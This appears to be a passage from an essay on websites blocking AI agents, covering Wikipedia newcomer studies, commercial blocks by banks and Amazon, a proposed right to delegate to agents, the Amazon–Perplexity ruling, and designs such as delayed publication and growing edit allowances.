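A system can also become less welcoming while its rules still let everyone in. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) investigated why the English Wikipedia had been losing active editors since 2007. They judged the first edits of newcomers from different years and found that well-meaning people were still arriving, but Wikipedia was rejecting more of their early work, often using automated tools. Newcomers whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay.

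Volunteers built these tools to cope with vandalism as Wikipedia grew, and ClueBot NG's outages show how useful such tools are. The harm they do is harder to see because it appears later, as a shortage of experienced editors. Suppose ten newcomers a month become regulars on a wiki, and each stays for two years on average. The wiki will settle at 240 regulars. If harsher filtering cuts the ten to six, it will settle at 144, with 40 per cent less review capacity. The administrators may not notice for months, because the existing regulars leave gradually.

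Both studies are about people, and agents have much less trouble with registration forms. The agents that flooded RubyGems, the library of Ruby software, opened many accounts. Requiring accounts could therefore turn away a third of a wiki's good edits while hardly slowing agents down.

During a flood, though, closing can be well worth it. On Hill and Shaw's typical wiki, only about 7 per cent of edits were bad before the change. On DSEWiki, the German programming wiki, agents made nearly all the edits during the flood, so closing it completely would have blocked almost no human contributions.

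These studies don't show whether agents' edits also prompt regulars to write more. Repeating Hill and Shaw's work today would require a better measure of quality, because agents' mistakes can remain unnoticed in fluent text.

### Websites that turned agents away

In October 2026 The Verge reported that users of Muse, Dots, Instinct and xAI's Grok found their agents could no longer use many popular websites. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes the report at length.

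| Company | What it does | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Block outside agents from customers' accounts | Security |
| Amazon | Blocks Muse | Muse's access breaks site policies |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licence | Agents must pay |
| Delta Air Lines | Stops agents booking tickets | None in the quoted report |
| Cars.com, Amtrak | No longer work with some agents, according to users | Unknown |

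The mildest way to refuse an agent is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the programs that should stay away. Amazon used it against several of OpenAI's programs, but the file is not legally binding and programs can ignore it (EMARKETER, *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*). Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, found that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey such files (*Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*). News sites such as Reuters and Time go further and allow only approved crawlers (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). Other owners forbid agents in their terms of use, or look for signs of automation and show a test meant to be easy only for people.

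Banks have the strongest reason to be strict, since a mistaken transfer can be hard to undo. Some customers have given agents their passwords. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes a person in the industry as saying that a bank could not treat the resulting transactions as unauthorised, which may make it harder for customers to get their money back. But Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents without having seen a rogue one. Schwab's head, Richard Wurster, said that the brokerage did not have to block agents often and that it wanted "control over authentication and the experience". Control over authentication protects customers, though control over the experience may mainly protect Schwab's relationship with them.

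Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it earns money from ads that shoppers see while they search. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle is worth less to advertisers.

Some website owners block agents unintentionally. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, describes how tests to check that visitors are human stopped agents even on the site of Walmart, one of Meta's partners. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026) warns non-profits that new default settings at Cloudflare may affect their donation pages. A charity that never decided to block agents could therefore be turning away donors.

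People lose time when websites block their agents, and may not find out why a task failed. According to Neely (2026) in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, Meta responded to the blocks by saying that a website that turns away an agent also turns away the customer behind it. That is true only if the customer gives up. If they visit Amazon themselves instead, Amazon gets the sale and can show them advertisements.

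People who have never used an agent may also face more tests to prove that they are human. The writer Molly White, quoted in *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, feared that websites defending themselves against scrapers would "go too far in the anti-human direction".

### Is there a right to send an agent?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who may use a website should normally be able to send an agent there. The argument starts from delegation between people, where someone acting on another person's authority exercises that person's right, not a new right of their own. On this view, an agent is a tool for using the web, like a browser, and a website shouldn't treat visitors differently because of the tool they choose. One author works for the AI company Imbue, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

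One objection is that websites may forbid customers to share an account with a friend, so they should be able to forbid sharing it with an agent. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend would otherwise have had to pay, while an agent was never going to become a customer. That is a good answer for the agent itself, but the company that supplies the agent does benefit, since it may charge for a service that depends on other people's websites.

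Under their proposal, agents would have to identify themselves and show that a user authorised them, though not necessarily name the user. Websites would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them because of server load, fraud or danger to others, but only if the restriction addressed a real risk, no milder one would do, and its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Protecting a business from competition would not be a valid reason. Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist would be acceptable, and so would keeping agents out of a support group meant for people.

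Website owners answer that they pay for the servers and never agreed to serve agents. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that US competition law generally does not oblige a company to help its rivals, so they want new legislation. They compare agents to screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, and to ad blockers. Both change how a user receives a page, and websites have to tolerate them.

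The comparison with screen readers supports a user's right to choose a tool but does not settle how much that tool may do. A screen reader normally reads a page that its user opened. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Until now, websites rarely needed a written limit on how often one customer could check for a table, because people got tired of checking. The customer Resy banned was entitled to look for a table, but his agent looked hundreds of times an hour. If agents kept to roughly what their users could do by hand, owners would have much less reason to object to the cost. Users would lose some convenience, but they could still do something else while the agent worked.

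The two sides also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Under the proposal, an owner needs evidence of a risk before restricting agents. Amazon can easily collect such evidence, but a volunteer with a small wiki can't. Even Wikimedia's engineers took days to find the scraper behind an outage. A duty that applied only to large platforms would avoid this problem and still cover most of the companies The Verge named.

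An American court has partly accepted the argument from delegation. In March 2026 Amazon won an order that barred Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on its site. An appeals court lifted the order in August because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked for a rehearing, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports, but the court left its ruling in place in September.

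The ruling concerned a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case. It also does not require Amazon to let agents in. The company can still block them by technical means, as its treatment of Muse shows.

### Who can still get in?

Websites that close to agents often make exceptions for companies they have a deal with. Meta has arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Pattison and colleagues also cite Meta's deal to license content from the publisher News Corp for up to $50 million a year.

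Such deals can be reasonable. In *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, McKay and Spina (2026) describe an old bargain in which websites let search engines in for free and got links in return. AI tools that answer questions directly send fewer readers back, so it is fair for a publisher to ask for money instead.

However, deals favour large companies even when everyone pays the same price. Suppose it costs $50,000 in legal and engineering work to connect an agent to one retailer. That is half a cent for each of Muse's 10 million accounts, but $50 for each user of an agent that has 1,000. Someone who runs an agent at home can hardly negotiate at all. Websites that close to protect themselves from Meta's agents may therefore make it harder for smaller competitors to challenge Meta.

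Disabled people may lose more than convenience. A person who can't use a mouse may find it exhausting to compare flights on six websites, and one who can't speak clearly may need help with a phone call. In November 2026 Meta let paying users have Muse phone businesses in the United States. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether such calls could count in Britain as a "reasonable adjustment", a change an organisation must make so that a disabled person isn't at a serious disadvantage. He also worries that people without such a need will misuse the argument.

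Loosemore raises this as a question and cites no ruling on it. A website could exempt disabled people from a ban on agents, but they would have to disclose a disability to do an ordinary errand. Allowing everyone an agent that works at about the pace of a person would be less intrusive. Offering a telephone line, as Britain's driving test agency does for learners whose online access it has suspended, helps some people but not those who find calls hardest.

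### Between open and closed

Hill and Shaw suggest that communities look for "more precise barriers to entry" or make bad contributions easier to remove. They did not test any particular barrier, but several designs fit the description.

A system can let anyone read while limiting writing. Open-source projects have long worked this way, and GitHub's new settings let them refuse outside proposals while everyone can still read the code. Plenty of evidence shows that limiting writing stops unwanted changes, and Hill and Shaw's figures give an idea of how much is lost when the limit also applies to people. A system might lose less with a narrower limit. For example, a wiki could let strangers correct existing pages but not create new ones. Open reading still needs rate limits, as Wikimedia's outage in May showed.

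Several Wikipedias use delayed publication, in which anyone can submit an edit but ordinary readers do not see it until a trusted member approves it. Brown University's calendar setting treats strangers' invitations similarly. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions and found that the system kept bad edits out of sight very effectively. It seemed to discourage some people without accounts, but its overall effect on the amount and quality of contributions was moderate at most. These results are more encouraging than Hill and Shaw's, but they come from large communities that had enough reviewers.

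Delaying edits would have been particularly helpful on DSEWiki, because the agents' messages were useful only if other agents could read them. For this to work, the wiki would also have had to hide waiting edits from its public page histories. But delay doesn't reduce the number of edits to review. If edits arrive faster than editors can check them, readers are still protected from bad edits, but good edits take longer and longer to appear.

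Open systems could also give newcomers a small allowance that grows with good conduct. A wiki might let a new account make two edits a day and double this after each week in which nobody has to undo its work, reaching 32 a day in the fifth week. Someone who corrects one date would never notice the limit. An operator with 500 new accounts could still make 1,000 edits on the first day, so the wiki would also need a cap on all new accounts together. New human users would then have to share that cap with the agents.

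Gmail treats new senders in much this way, but it also uses authentication and filters, so we can't tell from its experience how much the growing allowance achieves by itself. There is also no good test of such allowances with agents, which may behave well for five weeks and then receive new instructions or a new model.

Separate entrances for agents are spreading fastest, because businesses want the customers that agents bring. Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents, and Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others are developing an open standard for agents to deal with businesses, according to ClawBeat's summary. These entrances can give agents prices and stock levels directly, without making them load pages designed for people. Companies have so far been willing to build them, but there are no published figures on whether they reduce the load on the main website. Agents that find the separate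 entrance slow or expensive can still try the ordinary one.

A separate entrance also makes it practical to charge. Pattison and colleagues argue that small payments for web pages never caught on, largely because people did not want to decide whether each page was worth the price, and that agents could decide for them. At a tenth of a cent per check, an agent that looked for a restaurant table 4,800 times a day would cost its user $4.80 a day, while one that looked ten times would cost a cent.
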